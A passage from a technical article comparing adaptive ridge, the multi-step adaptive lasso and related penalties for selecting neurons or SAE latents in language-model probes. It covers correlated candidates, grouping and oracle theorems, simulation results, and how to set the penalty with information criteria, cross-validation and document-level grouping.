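The lasso reaches exactly zero in round 4, when the formula gives 0.5 − 0.1/0.1 = −0.5 and the maximum replaces it with 0. Adaptive ridge is still at 0.207.

The lasso is faster because it approximates the log penalty more closely in each round. Each round of either method minimises an upper bound on that penalty, and Zou and Li prove that the lasso's straight line is the lowest convex bound that touches the penalty at the old coefficient. If r is the ratio of the new coefficient's size to the old one's, ridge's parabola lies above the lasso's line by (r − 1)²/2, so ridge penalises large changes in a single round more than the lasso does.

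More rounds also make the lasso stricter. With K fixed at 0.1, a candidate needs a least-squares coefficient above 0.10 to survive the first round, 0.37 the second and 0.48 the third. The cutoff approaches 0.63 as the rounds continue, so stopping after the adaptive lasso (the second round) is more lenient than running the method to convergence.

MSA-lasso doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because it chooses a new λ in every round. Its final list does not correspond to an L0 penalty set in advance. Bühlmann and Meier describe the link to the log penalty as a heuristic. *Rejoinder* (2008), Zou and Li's reply to the commentaries, suggests viewing the method as a search for a better initial estimate for the one-step estimator.

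### When another round helps

Bühlmann and Meier simulated 500 candidates, with 100 observations for fitting and 50 for choosing λ. Either the first three or the first 25 candidates had real effects, all the same size. The correlation between neighbouring candidates ranged from 0 to 0.8 and decreased with distance. The table compares the adaptive lasso, which has two rounds, with a three-round version, averaged over 100 runs. The squared error measures how far the estimated coefficients are from the true ones.

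| Real candidates | Correlation | False positives, 2 rounds | False positives, 3 rounds | Squared error, 2 rounds | Squared error, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.10 | 2.93 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.19 | 2.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 0 | 32.91 | 27.43 | 6.15 | 6.25 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 8.42 | 6.35 | 1.57 | 1.73 |

With three real candidates, the third round removed up to about half of the false positives, and no run lost a real candidate. But the number of false positives varied a lot between runs. At zero correlation, its standard deviation after two rounds was 12, twice the average.

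With 25 real candidates, the third round still removed false positives, but the squared error rose slightly at every correlation. Even the second round had a larger error than the plain lasso. At zero correlation, more than 27 false positives remained, so about half or more of the selected candidates were still wrong. According to Zou and Li, the error rises because further rounds mainly add random variation once the initial estimate is good.

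Bühlmann and Meier also tried choosing the penalties of the first two rounds jointly. This helped little with three real candidates, but with 25 real candidates and a correlation of 0.8, it reduced false positives to 2.76, compared with 6.35 after the third round of separate tuning. Tuning each round separately takes less computation but can miss a better combination of penalties.

The real-data example for the multi-step adaptive lasso used 2,587 measurements of gene activity in yeast under heat stress and 666 candidate DNA patterns that might help control it. The lasso selected 91 patterns and the third round left 28, while the squared prediction error on new data hardly changed, from 0.6193 to 0.6226. The shorter list saves work for a laboratory that must test each pattern, as it would for a researcher who must examine each neuron. But nobody knew the true patterns, so the example doesn't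 show that the 28 were the right ones.

### Candidates that the first round almost misses

A poor first estimate can make the multi-step adaptive lasso remove a neuron permanently. Suppose that a neuron for French verb endings would have a coefficient of 0.9 given the final values of the other coefficients, but the first lasso gives it only 0.1 because a correlated neuron has absorbed most of the effect. With K = 0.1, the next update is 0.9 − 0.1/0.1, which is negative, so the coefficient is set to zero and stays there. Adaptive ridge would also push this coefficient towards zero, since 0.1 is below its dividing line of 0.13, but it would take several rounds, and changes in the other coefficients might reverse this in the meantime.

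Ghosh, Gupta and Ghosh (2026), in *L-PASSO*, prove that the adaptive lasso drops real candidates whose initial estimates are too small relative to λ. Their alternative uses the initial estimate to set the scale of a log penalty, which it minimises directly. This penalty is as steep at zero as the adaptive lasso's but flattens as the coefficient grows, so a strong candidate can still be selected despite a poor initial estimate. An initial estimate of exactly zero still excludes a candidate. In simulations with four designs, their method recovered the exact support more often than the lasso, the adaptive lasso and several other penalties.

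Theory gives some support for repeated reweighting when the first estimate is good enough. Huang and Zhang (2011), in *Estimation And Selection Via Absolute Penalized Convex Minimization*, cover logistic as well as linear regression. Under their conditions, the upper bound on the error after ℓ rounds is

(1 − r^ℓ)R∞ + r^ℓR₀,

where R₀ is the bound for the first lasso, R∞ is the bound that the process approaches, and r is a number below 1. If R∞ is smaller than R₀, each round tightens the bound, although the actual error need not fall every time. The theorem requires weights that stay finite at zero. The weights of Candès and colleagues can meet this requirement after rescaling, but the plain 1/|β| of MSA-lasso cannot.

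### Accuracy and speed compared with adaptive ridge

In the simulations that included stepwise search, Frommlet and Nuel also compared adaptive ridge with five rounds of adaptive lasso and with SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), a penalty that rises like the lasso's for small coefficients and levels off for large ones. The smaller problem had ten real effects among 50 candidates, and the larger one had 25 among 500.

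For each method, Frommlet and Nuel fitted models at different values of λ and kept the one with the best BIC. In the larger problem they also tried mBIC, a stricter version for many candidates. This adaptive lasso therefore differs from MSA-lasso, which is tuned for prediction. The table gives averages over 200 runs, with the time for adaptive ridge set to 1.

| Problem | Method | Real candidates found | False positives | Total errors | Time |
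|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, BIC | SCAD | 40.1% | 0.69 | 6.68 | 0.9 |
| 50, BIC | Adaptive ridge | 40.3% | 0.74 | 6.71 | 1 |
| 50, BIC | Adaptive lasso | 39.6% | 0.67 | 6.71 | 16.5 |
| 500, BIC | SCAD | 33.4% | 7.36 | 24.02 | 0.7 |
| 500, BIC | Adaptive ridge | 34.7% | 10.40 | 26.75 | 1 |
| 500, BIC | Adaptive lasso | 35.2% | 9.58 | 25.78 | 14.0 |
| 500, mBIC | SCAD | 11.9% | 0.09 | 22.12 | 0.7 |
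| 500, mBIC | Adaptive ridge | 12.5% | 0.10 | 21.97 | 1 |
| 500, mBIC | Adaptive lasso | 12.5% | 0.12 | 22.00 | 13.8 |

The methods were about equally accurate except in the larger problem with BIC, where adaptive ridge made the most errors of the three. Adaptive ridge is designed to minimise the criterion, and it matched the lowest BIC found by any method in 48% of those runs, compared with 1% for the adaptive lasso and none for SCAD. But BIC is too lenient with so many candidates, so a lower BIC meant more false positives. Changing the criterion had a much larger effect than changing the method. Under mBIC, adaptive ridge had almost no false positives but found only an eighth of the real candidates.

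Adaptive ridge lost its large speed advantage over the adaptive lasso in Poisson regression, where it was slower in all three comparisons, by a factor of about 1.4 in the smaller problem and 3 in the larger one. Part of the reason is again that adaptive ridge ran in plain R code, while the lasso software ran in efficient C code. The lasso software took nearly the same time for both kinds of regression. Logistic probes are closer to the Poisson case because logistic and Poisson regression both lack a direct solution to the ridge problem.

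*Iteratively re-weighted least squares minimization for sparse recovery* (2008) also describes ridge rounds as much less computationally demanding than weighted lasso problems. For linear regression, however, the difference depends on the algorithm. Bühlmann and Meier note that the LARS algorithm computes lasso solutions for every λ in time proportional to np·min(n, p), where n is the number of observations and p the number of candidates. With 1,000 passages and the 8,192 neurons of a Pythia 1B layer, that is on the order of 8 billion operations. One round of adaptive ridge takes about 9 billion and covers only one λ. Actual running times also depend on how well each calculation suits the hardware.

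In a small series of signal-recovery experiments, Candès and colleagues found that reweighted L1 had lower errors than the reweighted ridge method FOCUSS, or needed fewer measurements. They attribute this partly to the first round, since an ordinary lasso already favours sparse solutions, unlike ordinary ridge regression. Adding a constant to the ridge weights and gradually reducing it did not close the gap. These results seem to conflict with Frommlet and Nuel's, but Candès and colleagues were recovering signals from fewer measurements than unknowns, while Frommlet and Nuel had 300 observations and at most 75 candidates after screening.

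### Choosing a method for a probe

Adaptive ridge suits a linear probe when the researcher wants to set an explicit penalty per neuron, such as a BIC penalty, and has many more examples than candidate neurons. The researcher can then compute XᵀX once and reuse it for every round and every λ. The code is also short enough to adapt to an unusual model.

MSA-lasso is more convenient when the goal is a shorter list that still predicts well and there is enough data to set some aside for validation. It also suits long lists of candidates, because later rounds need to consider only those that the first lasso keeps. With 1,000 passages, the first lasso in a linear probe keeps at most 1,000 of the 8,192 neurons. For a logistic probe, MSA-lasso can use existing lasso software, and the speed results give no clear reason to prefer adaptive ridge.

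The number of rounds should depend on how many neurons carry the information. If a few carry most of it, a third round will probably remove false positives and do little harm. If dozens contribute, the simulations with 25 real candidates are a reason to compare each round with the plain lasso on held-out text and stop when the predictions get noticeably worse.

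## What happens when the candidates are correlated?

When two candidates are correlated, each one's coefficient depends on the other's, and the formulas for a single coefficient no longer apply. We can still solve by hand the extreme case, where two neurons have identical activations.

### Two identical candidates

Let β₁ and β₂ be the coefficients of the two copies. The fit depends only on their sum, so each round of adaptive ridge divides the sum in the way that makes the penalty w₁β₁² + w₂β₂² smallest. That happens when β₁/β₂ = w₂/w₁, which means that the copies share the effect in inverse proportion to their weights. Each weight is the inverse square of the previous coefficient (neglecting δ), so

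new β₁/β₂ = (old β₁/β₂)².

Each step therefore squares the ratio. If one copy starts 1% ahead, the ratio is 1.02 after one step, 1.37 after five, 163 after nine and about 26,600 after ten.

An exact tie stays tied, because the square of 1 is 1, but tied copies face a higher price. Suppose that m copies share a sum s equally. Each has a coefficient of s/m and a weight of m²/s², so the penalty in the next round is m times what a single candidate with coefficient s would face. The update for the sum becomes

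new s = b s²/(s² + mK),

where b is the least-squares coefficient that one copy would have alone and K is again the penalty in units of average squared error. This is the earlier update for a single candidate with mK in place of K, so m tied copies survive only if b² exceeds 4mK. The table shows two copies with b = 0.9 and K = 0.12.

| Round | Copy that starts 1% ahead | Its rival | Each copy in an exact tie |
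|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.422 | 0.425 |
| 6 | 0.260 | 0.189 | 0.224 |
| 8 | 0.311 | 0.087 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.003 | 0.139 |
| 12 | 0.679 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Limit | 0.737 | 0 | 0 |

A single copy would settle at 0.737, and the copy with the 1% lead also reaches that value once the other copy has gone to zero. The tied copies both vanish, since 0.81 is less than 4 × 2 × 0.12 = 0.96. With a lead of only 0.01%, both coefficients still collapse, because they shrink before the gap between them becomes large. An L0 penalty would never remove both copies of a useful neuron in this way.

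Real neurons are rarely exact copies, so one usually starts with a larger coefficient. But when two neurons are nearly identical, which one starts larger depends on small chance differences in the sample, and a different set of passages could reverse the order. The multi-step adaptive lasso chooses between copies even faster. Its second round gives the whole effect to whichever copy had the larger coefficient in the first round, and the first round doesn't favor either copy, because its penalty is the same however the total coefficient is divided between them.

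### When correlated candidates survive together

Two neurons may also be correlated while each carries some information of its own. Let ρ be their correlation, and suppose that both have the same real effect and have settled at the same coefficient x. If one moves slightly ahead, the weighted ridge equations give

new gap = old gap × (2K/x²)/(1 − ρ + K/x²).

The gap closes again only if x² is greater than K/(1 − ρ). For uncorrelated candidates, x must exceed √K, which every surviving coefficient already does. At a correlation of 0.9, x² must exceed 10K. For identical candidates, no coefficient is large enough, so any lead grows.

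Adaptive ridge can nevertheless keep a correlated pair at smaller effect sizes than the L0 penalty it approximates. If both real effects equal β and there is no noise, adaptive ridge can keep both candidates when β² exceeds 4K/[(1 − ρ)(1 + ρ)²]. An exact search with the matching L0 penalty of 4K keeps both only when β² exceeds 4K/[(1 − ρ)(1 + ρ)], a threshold 1.8 times as high when ρ is 0.8. These formulas follow from the update rule for two candidates with positive correlation and effects of the same sign.

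### What the grouping theorem covers

Statisticians often credit broken adaptive ridge (BAR), the version without δ, with a "grouping effect", but the theorem behind it is much narrower than the claim that this effect lets BAR handle correlated predictors. Mahmoudi, Li and colleagues (2025) make that claim in *Variable Selection with Broken Adaptive Ridge Regression for Interval-Censored Competing Risks Data* and list the effect among the method's advantages.

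*Broken Adaptive Ridge Regression for Right-Censored Survival Data* contains a version whose proof takes only a few lines. Scale every candidate to unit length and let r be the vector of residuals, the part of y that the model leaves unexplained. A coefficient that has settled at a nonzero value satisfies xⱼᵀr = λ/βⱼ. Subtracting this equation for two candidates gives 1/βᵢ − 1/βⱼ = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀr/λ. The distance between two candidates of unit length is √(2(1 − ρ)), and the residuals cannot be longer than y, so

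|1/βᵢ − 1/βⱼ| ≤ ‖y‖ √(2(1 − ρ))/λ.

The bound applies only if both coefficients are nonzero, a condition Seon and colleagues also state in their version. It doesn't imply that correlated candidates enter or leave the model together. If the candidates are identical, the theorem implies that two surviving copies have equal coefficients, but by the squaring rule, the algorithm moves away from equality as soon as one coefficient is larger.

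The bound can also be very loose. In the units used for K, its right-hand side is √(2(1 − ρ))/K when the labels have variance 1. At a correlation of 0.99 and K = 0.1, this is 1.4, so if one coefficient is 0.5, the other lies between 0.29 and 1.71. But K shrinks as the amount of data grows. With 1,000 passages, a noise variance of 0.5 and the penalty that matches BIC, K is about 0.0009 and the bound is about 164, so the other coefficient could be anything above 0.006.

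### The conditions for selecting the right set

BAR also has an "oracle" theorem like the adaptive lasso's, under which the probability of selecting the true support approaches 1 as the number of observations n grows. The 2020 paper on survival data proves this for cases where observation may end before the event occurs, and cites an earlier proof by Dai and colleagues for ordinary linear regression.

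Two of the conditions are hard to meet in a language model. The eigenvalues of the candidates' correlation matrix must stay above some positive constant, which rules out candidates that are almost exact combinations of others. The number of candidates must also grow more slowly than the square root of n. (The printed conditions on λ would even allow λ = 0, which selects everything. Seon and colleagues include the missing requirement that λ grow without limit, though more slowly than √n.)

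A condition about growth doesn't set a required sample size, but it gives a sense of scale. With 1,000 passages, √n is about 32. For √n to reach 8,192, the number of neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B, a researcher would need 67 million examples. That many words of text are easy to obtain, but neighbouring words are not independent observations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, between 10,700 and 31,100 SAE latents per example differ between the original and the altered input, and so receive a nonzero score for their effect on the output. For √n to reach those counts, a researcher would need between 114 million and 967 million examples. The paper's 234 coarse components would need about 55,000.

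The eigenvalue condition always fails when there are fewer examples than neurons. For instance, a correlation matrix for 8,192 neurons estimated from 1,000 passages has at least 7,192 eigenvalues equal to zero. The survival paper therefore shortens the list of candidates first and applies BAR to those that remain. It proves an oracle theorem for this combination too, but the shortened list must grow more slowly than the cube root of n, and the candidates within any small set that could remain must not be too correlated.

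### How correlated are neurons?

Even with plenty of text, some groups of neurons come close to violating the eigenvalue condition. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted pairs of neurons with a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, while models answered true-or-false questions. They found 21,644 such pairs in Llama-2-7B and 907,352 in Phi-2, a smaller model, across the first, middle and last layers combined. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, so each neuron in those layers is this strongly correlated with an average of 1.3 others in its layer. Phi-2 has 10,240 neurons per layer, and the average is about 59.

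These averages may combine large clusters with many neurons that have no close partner. A pair with a correlation of 0.8 doesn't violate the condition by itself, but it caps the smallest eigenvalue at 0.2. A pair with a correlation of 0.99 caps it at 0.01.

Neurons that respond to similar things seem to be more dependent on each other than neurons picked at random. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) measured the effective dimension of groups of neurons that affect how models predict rare words. Effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which a group's activations vary. In three Pythia models, it was 72% to 79% of the number of neurons in these groups, compared with 88% or 89% in random groups. The difference is moderate, but dependence among related neurons affects a probe more than the average dependence across all neurons, because the candidates that compete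 for a label are likely to be related.

How correlated the candidates are also depends on the layer. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations in some layers of GPT-2 models vary mainly along a small number of directions, while other layers are much better conditioned. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports a similar low-rank structure in the outputs of attention, the part of a model that moves information between words. A researcher can check a layer for this structure before fitting a probe by computing the eigenvalues of the layer's correlation matrix.

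### How correlated are SAE latents?

For SAE latents, having correlated activations is different from having similar directions. Two latents may have nearly the same dictionary direction (also called a decoder direction) but fire on different words, and the predictors in a regression on their activations would then have little correlation.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), the largest recent study of such overlap, covers more than 600 SAEs. It counts two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In the median SAE, the top quarter of latents, ranked by average share of total activation, had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. A method that favours strong candidates may therefore tend to pick latents with more redundant partners than average.

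Many of these pairs would not look like duplicates in the data used to fit a probe. On average, 21.5% of the pairs with similar directions fired at largely separate positions, and in another 15.3%, one latent's firing positions lay largely within the other's. In Zhang and Wang's example from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample but only seven times together, yet adding either direction to the model's activations had a similar effect on its predictions. If both latents helped to predict a label, an L0 penalty would count them as two features, although they may function as one in the model.

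Correlations between latents can depend on whether activations are measured per word or per passage. Two latents that never fire on the same word may still be strongly correlated when researchers average their activations over passages, as in the French probes, because the words that trigger them appear in the same texts.

Some latents fire together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranged the latents of SAEs for two vision models in a tree and compared those under the same parent. For about 1,700 latents in one model and 700 in the other, more than half of the inputs that activated either the latent or its closest sibling activated both. Most latents remained distinct. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) offers a reason to expect limited overlap in standard SAEs, whose way of selecting latents encourages nearly perpendicular directions.

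A dictionary that is too large can still contain many near-equivalent latents. In an experiment on artificial data, *Position* (2025) trained SAEs with 160 latents to represent 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the features well, but several latents matched the same feature almost equally well, so the best match changed easily between training runs. The blending of correlated features described in *Sparse but Wrong* is a separate problem, because no regression on the finished latents can undo it.

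### Why the lasso needs a stricter condition

The lasso can also fail when candidates are correlated but not duplicates. Zhou, van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009), in *Adaptive Lasso for High Dimensional Regression and Gaussian Graphical Modeling*, describe the "irrepresentable condition", which is necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the true support reliably. The condition concerns the coefficients one gets by predicting each irrelevant candidate from the real ones by least squares. For each irrelevant candidate, these coefficients, each multiplied by the sign of the corresponding real candidate's effect, must add up to less than 1 in absolute value. Nobody can check this in practice, because it requires knowing which candidates are real.

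The condition fails, for example, when two uncorrelated real candidates each have an effect of 1 and an irrelevant third has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, because the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Without noise, the irrelevant candidate has a correlation of 0.85 with the target, compared with 0.71 for each real one. It enters the lasso first as λ falls from a high value, and it stays for every λ above zero, even with unlimited data. A neuron that responds weakly to both French verbs and French function words could displace more specific neurons in this way.

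Adaptive ridge removes the irrelevant candidate in this example. With K = 0.1, the candidate's coefficient falls from 0.245 in the first round to 0.083 in the second and 0.011 in the third, while the real coefficients settle at 0.887. The first ridge regression gives the irrelevant candidate a smaller coefficient than the real ones, and reweighting widens the difference. The adaptive lasso can correct the mistake for the same reason.

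Zhou and colleagues prove how far the adaptive lasso relaxes the condition. They use a stricter sum that ignores the signs, and its limit is slightly below 1/d instead of 1, where d is the first estimate's largest error on any irrelevant candidate. If d is at most 0.1, the sum can be almost 10. In exchange, the real coefficients must exceed a minimum size, which grows as the irrelevant candidates resemble the real ones more closely. With a sum of 1.2 and errors of up to 0.1, that minimum is at least 0.24.

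A related problem arises inside an SAE, where the dictionary directions are the candidates and a single vector of activations replaces the labels. If the directions overlap little, the irrepresentable condition can hold for inputs that use only a few of them, even when the dictionary has more entries than dimensions. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that dictionaries for language models necessarily violate the condition because they have more entries than dimensions. Adaptive weights are not a sure remedy here either, since the adaptive lasso can collapse when the directions overlap strongly, as a later section explains.

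### Simulations with correlated candidates

Frommlet and Nuel tested adaptive ridge on a problem small enough to search exhaustively. They used 50 observations and 15 candidates, five of which had real effects of 0.5, with a noise variance of 1. One design gave every pair of candidates the same correlation. For each setting, they ran 500 simulations and compared adaptive ridge, using a penalty of log(n)/4, to the subset with the best BIC. In the table, the false discovery rate is the average share of selected candidates that are irrelevant, and errors include relevant candidates missed and irrelevant ones selected.

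| Correlation | Real found, exhaustive | Real found, adaptive ridge | False discovery rate, exhaustive | False discovery rate, adaptive ridge | Errors, exhaustive | Errors, adaptive ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 79% | 83% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 74% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 2.38 | 2.02 |
| 0.8 | 49% | 54% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 3.41 | 3.19 |

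Adaptive ridge usually found the subset with the best BIC at low correlations, but missed it increasingly often from a correlation of 0.3 upward. It still made fewer errors than the exhaustive search at every positive correlation in this design. In a second design, where correlation decreased with distance, it made fewer errors in six of nine settings. There, it found 62% of the real candidates at a correlation of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. That jump is too large to be chance over 500 independent datasets, so each setting may have used a single set of candidate values, and the general pattern is more informative than any one setting.

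The formulas for correlated pairs may explain why missing the best BIC did little harm. If we extend them to five equal effects with a common correlation of 0.8 and ignore noise, adaptive ridge can keep all five when each effect exceeds about 0.33, while the exhaustive search keeps all five only when each exceeds about 0.56. The true effects were 0.5, so the exhaustive search would drop one that adaptive ridge can keep.

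The main limit, however, was the data. At a correlation of 0.8, even a researcher who knew which five candidates were real would estimate each effect of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.28. Making the estimates as precise as they would be with uncorrelated candidates would take about four times as many observations. A perfect L0 solver therefore wouldn't have been enough, and the exhaustive search missed half of the real candidates.

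More recent simulations with BAR support a similar conclusion. Seon and colleagues used ten candidates, three of them real, with correlations that decreased with distance. In their hardest case, neighbouring candidates had a correlation of 0.6, there were 150 observations, and 40% of the survival times were incomplete. BAR found exactly the right set in 85.5% of runs and the adaptive lasso in 92.5%. BAR missed more real candidates, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that its grouping effect helps with correlation. With 300 observations, both methods were right every time. Small differences between methods deserve little weight, because some other rows of the table are inconsistent. For example, the lasso is listed as missing 2.4 of the three real candidates on average but finding the right set in 75% of runs.

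### More candidates than observations

When the list of candidates is long, some will be correlated in the sample by chance, even if they are independent. With 10,000 independent candidates and 100 observations, there are about 50 million pairs, and the largest sample correlation is typically above 0.5.

Frommlet and Nuel simulated this situation with 100 observations, between 100 and 10,000 independent candidates, and 24 real effects of varying size. They first kept only the 100 candidates most strongly associated with the outcome, which noticeably improved adaptive ridge's results. They compared it with a stepwise search that also began by screening candidates one at a time. As the list grew, the stepwise search usually reached better values of both BIC and mBIC, the stricter version for long lists. But adaptive ridge made fewer errors in total because it admitted fewer false candidates,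 even though it also found fewer real ones.

It is unclear how much of this caution was useful selection and how much was just a stricter penalty. Frommlet and Nuel could not determine from their simulations whether the rule of dividing the L0 penalty by four is too strict when candidates outnumber observations. BIC was again too lenient for long lists of candidates.

Starting weights matter most when candidates compete closely. In the earlier example with three starts, random weights produced the most accurate solution, but BIC would have rejected it. The standard start kept a false candidate in place of a real one. Frommlet and Nuel found that solutions from different starts usually had very similar values of the criterion.

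### Keeping correlated candidates together

One remedy is to add a constant ridge penalty that does not change from round to round. Suppose that it adds κx² to the penalty on a coefficient x. The condition for two equally strong candidates to survive together then becomes

x² > K/(1 − ρ + κ).

With κ above zero, even identical candidates can all keep nonzero coefficients if x² exceeds K/κ. For a probe with K = 0.0009 and coefficients of 0.2, a κ of 0.03 is enough. With K = 0.1, κ would have to exceed 2.5, which would shrink the coefficients severely. A small ridge term therefore helps mainly when there are many observations. It should also stay in the final refit, because unpenalised regression on near-duplicates gives unstable coefficients.

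The elastic net applies the same idea to the lasso by adding a ridge penalty. The simulations in *High-dimensional regression in practice* included blocks of variables with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, and the elastic net was a good choice for finding as many real candidates as possible when correlations were high. The study did not test adaptive ridge. The disadvantage of the elastic net is that it selects more candidates, and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* warns that more grouping and shrinkage can make SAE features harder to interpret.

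A researcher can also select groups instead of single candidates. *Structured Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Receptive Fields in Salamander Retinal Ganglion Cells* (2026) describes a case where this is suitable, because the aim is to find the region of an image that a cell responds to. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so it matters little which one a lasso chooses. Likewise, a cluster of neurons that respond to French may be a more sensible answer than one of its neurons.

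Adaptive ridge can do this with a small change, which is to give every member of a group the same weight, the inverse of the sum of the group's squared coefficients. A group of identical candidates then survives when b² exceeds 4K, by the calculation for tied copies. This is the same threshold as for a single candidate, regardless of how many copies the group contains.

It is hard to decide which latents belong in a group. According to *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), two latents can match in their decoder directions, activations, effects on the output or descriptions, and they may match by one of these measures but not another. For example, the latents for "the" and for possessives have similar effects but rarely fire together, so grouping by correlation would not put them together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) estimates how each latent in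 a pair affects the other's chance of firing, then groups latents with strong links, whether they tend to fire together or to exclude one another. This could catch some of the cases that correlation misses.

Some correlations are accidents of the dataset. If the French passages happened to discuss farming more often than the others, a neuron for farming would be correlated with a neuron for French, but the two would not be interchangeable. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) distinguishes true substitutes, where keeping one variable is enough, from variables that are correlated only in the data at hand, which a method should all keep. For a probe, a researcher could check whether the correlations hold in a different collection of texts before merging any neurons.

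Running adaptive ridge from many random starting weights takes little compute and shows which choices are arbitrary. If two neurons are identical, the random weights break the tie, and each neuron is selected in about half of the runs. A rule that keeps only candidates selected in most runs could therefore discard both, so it is better to count how often any member of a group is selected. Varying the starting weights tests only how much the result depends on the algorithm, so testing how much it depends on the passages requires resampling the data, which the next section covers.

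## How should the penalty be set when the true number of features is unknown?

Resampling the passages shows which neurons a method selects reliably, but the length of the list depends mostly on λ. Raising λ produces a shorter list from the same activations, so a finding that "12 neurons encode French" partly reflects the chosen penalty. The same problem affects SAEs, which learn mixed features when researchers set the wrong number of active latents.

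Practical needs can also influence how many features are kept. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses a lasso-type penalty to find neurons that distinguish AI-written from human text. The researchers ruled out the strictest penalties because these left fewer than 22 neurons, too few for their planned interventions. This is sensible for planning an experiment, but the length of the resulting list is weak evidence of how many neurons are involved.

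### Penalties from information criteria

An information criterion adds a penalty for each selected candidate to −2 times the log-likelihood, and the model with the lowest total is chosen. Frommlet and Nuel discuss four such criteria. Here n is the number of observations, p the number of candidates and k the number selected.

- AIC charges 2 per candidate and aims at good prediction.
- BIC charges log n. With a fixed list of candidates, it finds the true model with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows.
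- mBIC (modified BIC) charges log(np²/4²). Its purpose is to limit the chance of even one false selection from a long list.
- EBIC (extended BIC) charges k log n + 2γ log C(p, k) in total, where C(p, k) is the number of possible subsets of size k and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Under certain conditions, it finds the true model even when candidates outnumber observations.

The table applies these per-feature penalties to 10,000 independent examples and the 8,192 neurons of a Pythia 1B layer. The adaptive ridge penalty is a quarter of the per-feature penalty, so for BIC it is log(10,000)/4 = 2.30. The last column gives the expected number of neurons selected if all of them were uncorrelated noise.

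| Criterion | Price per neuron | Adaptive ridge penalty | Expected false selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 0.50 | 1,289 |
| BIC | 9.21 | 2.30 | 20 |
| mBIC | 24.46 | 6.11 | 0.006 |
| EBIC, γ = 1 (first neuron) | 27.23 | 6.81 | 0.001 |

BIC penalizes long lists only lightly because it corresponds to treating every subset as equally likely in advance. Most subsets of 8,192 neurons contain about half of them, so this amounts to expecting about 4,096 real candidates. In mBIC, the constant 4 is a prior guess at the number of real candidates. Changing it to 400 lowers the penalty per candidate from 24.5 to 15.2 and the cutoff for an effect from 4.9 to 3.9 standard errors. Both criteria therefore still depend on an assumption about the unknown number, although a hundredfold change in mBIC's guess moves the cutoff only moderately.

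The factor of four is only a guide when neurons are correlated, so it is safer to score a path of solutions with the original criterion. In this example, a path from 0.3 to 10 would cover all four criteria. The researcher still has to choose a criterion, but can see how much the choice matters.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation fits the probe on part of the data, measures its error on the rest, and picks the λ with the lowest average error. It requires no guess about the number of features, but like any tuning for prediction, it tends to include irrelevant candidates because they add little error. Suppose the neurons are uncorrelated and standardised, the noise variance is 1 and there are 10,000 examples. Leaving out a real neuron with an effect of 0.05 raises the expected squared error by 0.0025. Adding an arbitrary irrelevant neuron raises it by only about 0.0001, or somewhat more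 if the neuron fits the training data well by chance.

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) shows the result on partly real data. The outcome was vitamin production in 115 samples of a bacterium, and the candidates were the activity levels of 4,088 genes. Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which made the other 4,082 irrelevant. The lasso model with the best cross-validation score still contained 14 of these irrelevant genes.

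The simulations in *High-dimensional regression in practice* support the same conclusion. With independent candidates, the lasso, the elastic net and the adaptive lasso, all tuned by cross-validation, never reached a precision (the share of selected candidates that are real) above 55%. Adaptive ridge shrinks strong coefficients less than the lasso does, which removes one reason for choosing a small λ, but including irrelevant neurons still adds little to the prediction error.

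A common remedy is to take the smallest support whose error is within one standard error of the lowest error. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) suggests looking for a penalty that makes the selection highly stable across resamples while losing as little accuracy as possible.

### Words from the same document

BIC treats the n observations as independent, but words from the same document share a topic, an author and often a label. Suppose that each document has m words. Let ρ₁ be the correlation of a neuron's activations between words of the same document, and ρ₂ the correlation of the probe's errors. The usual formula then understates the variance of the neuron's coefficient by a factor of about

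1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂.

With 100 words per document, ρ₁ = 0.2 and ρ₂ = 0.5, the factor is 10.9, so 10,000 words carry about as much information as 917 independent ones. The apparent improvement in fit from an irrelevant neuron is 10.9 times as large on average, while BIC's penalty stays at 9.21. The chance that this improvement exceeds the penalty rises from 0.24% to about 36%.

Treating the document as the unit of observation avoids this:

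1. Put all words from a document in one group, along with any near-copies of the document.
2. In cross-validation, hold out whole groups.
3. In resampling, draw whole groups and include all their words.
4. For BIC, average each neuron's activations within a group and let n be the number of groups.

Averaging almost erases a latent that fires on one word in a hundred. For such latents, it is better to keep the individual words and use resampled documents instead of BIC to set the penalty.

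Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, when they looked for neurons associated with false details in citations by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model. They averaged each neuron's contribution over the words of a field, such as the title, and kept all references on the same topic together in either the training or the test data.

### When many small effects are real

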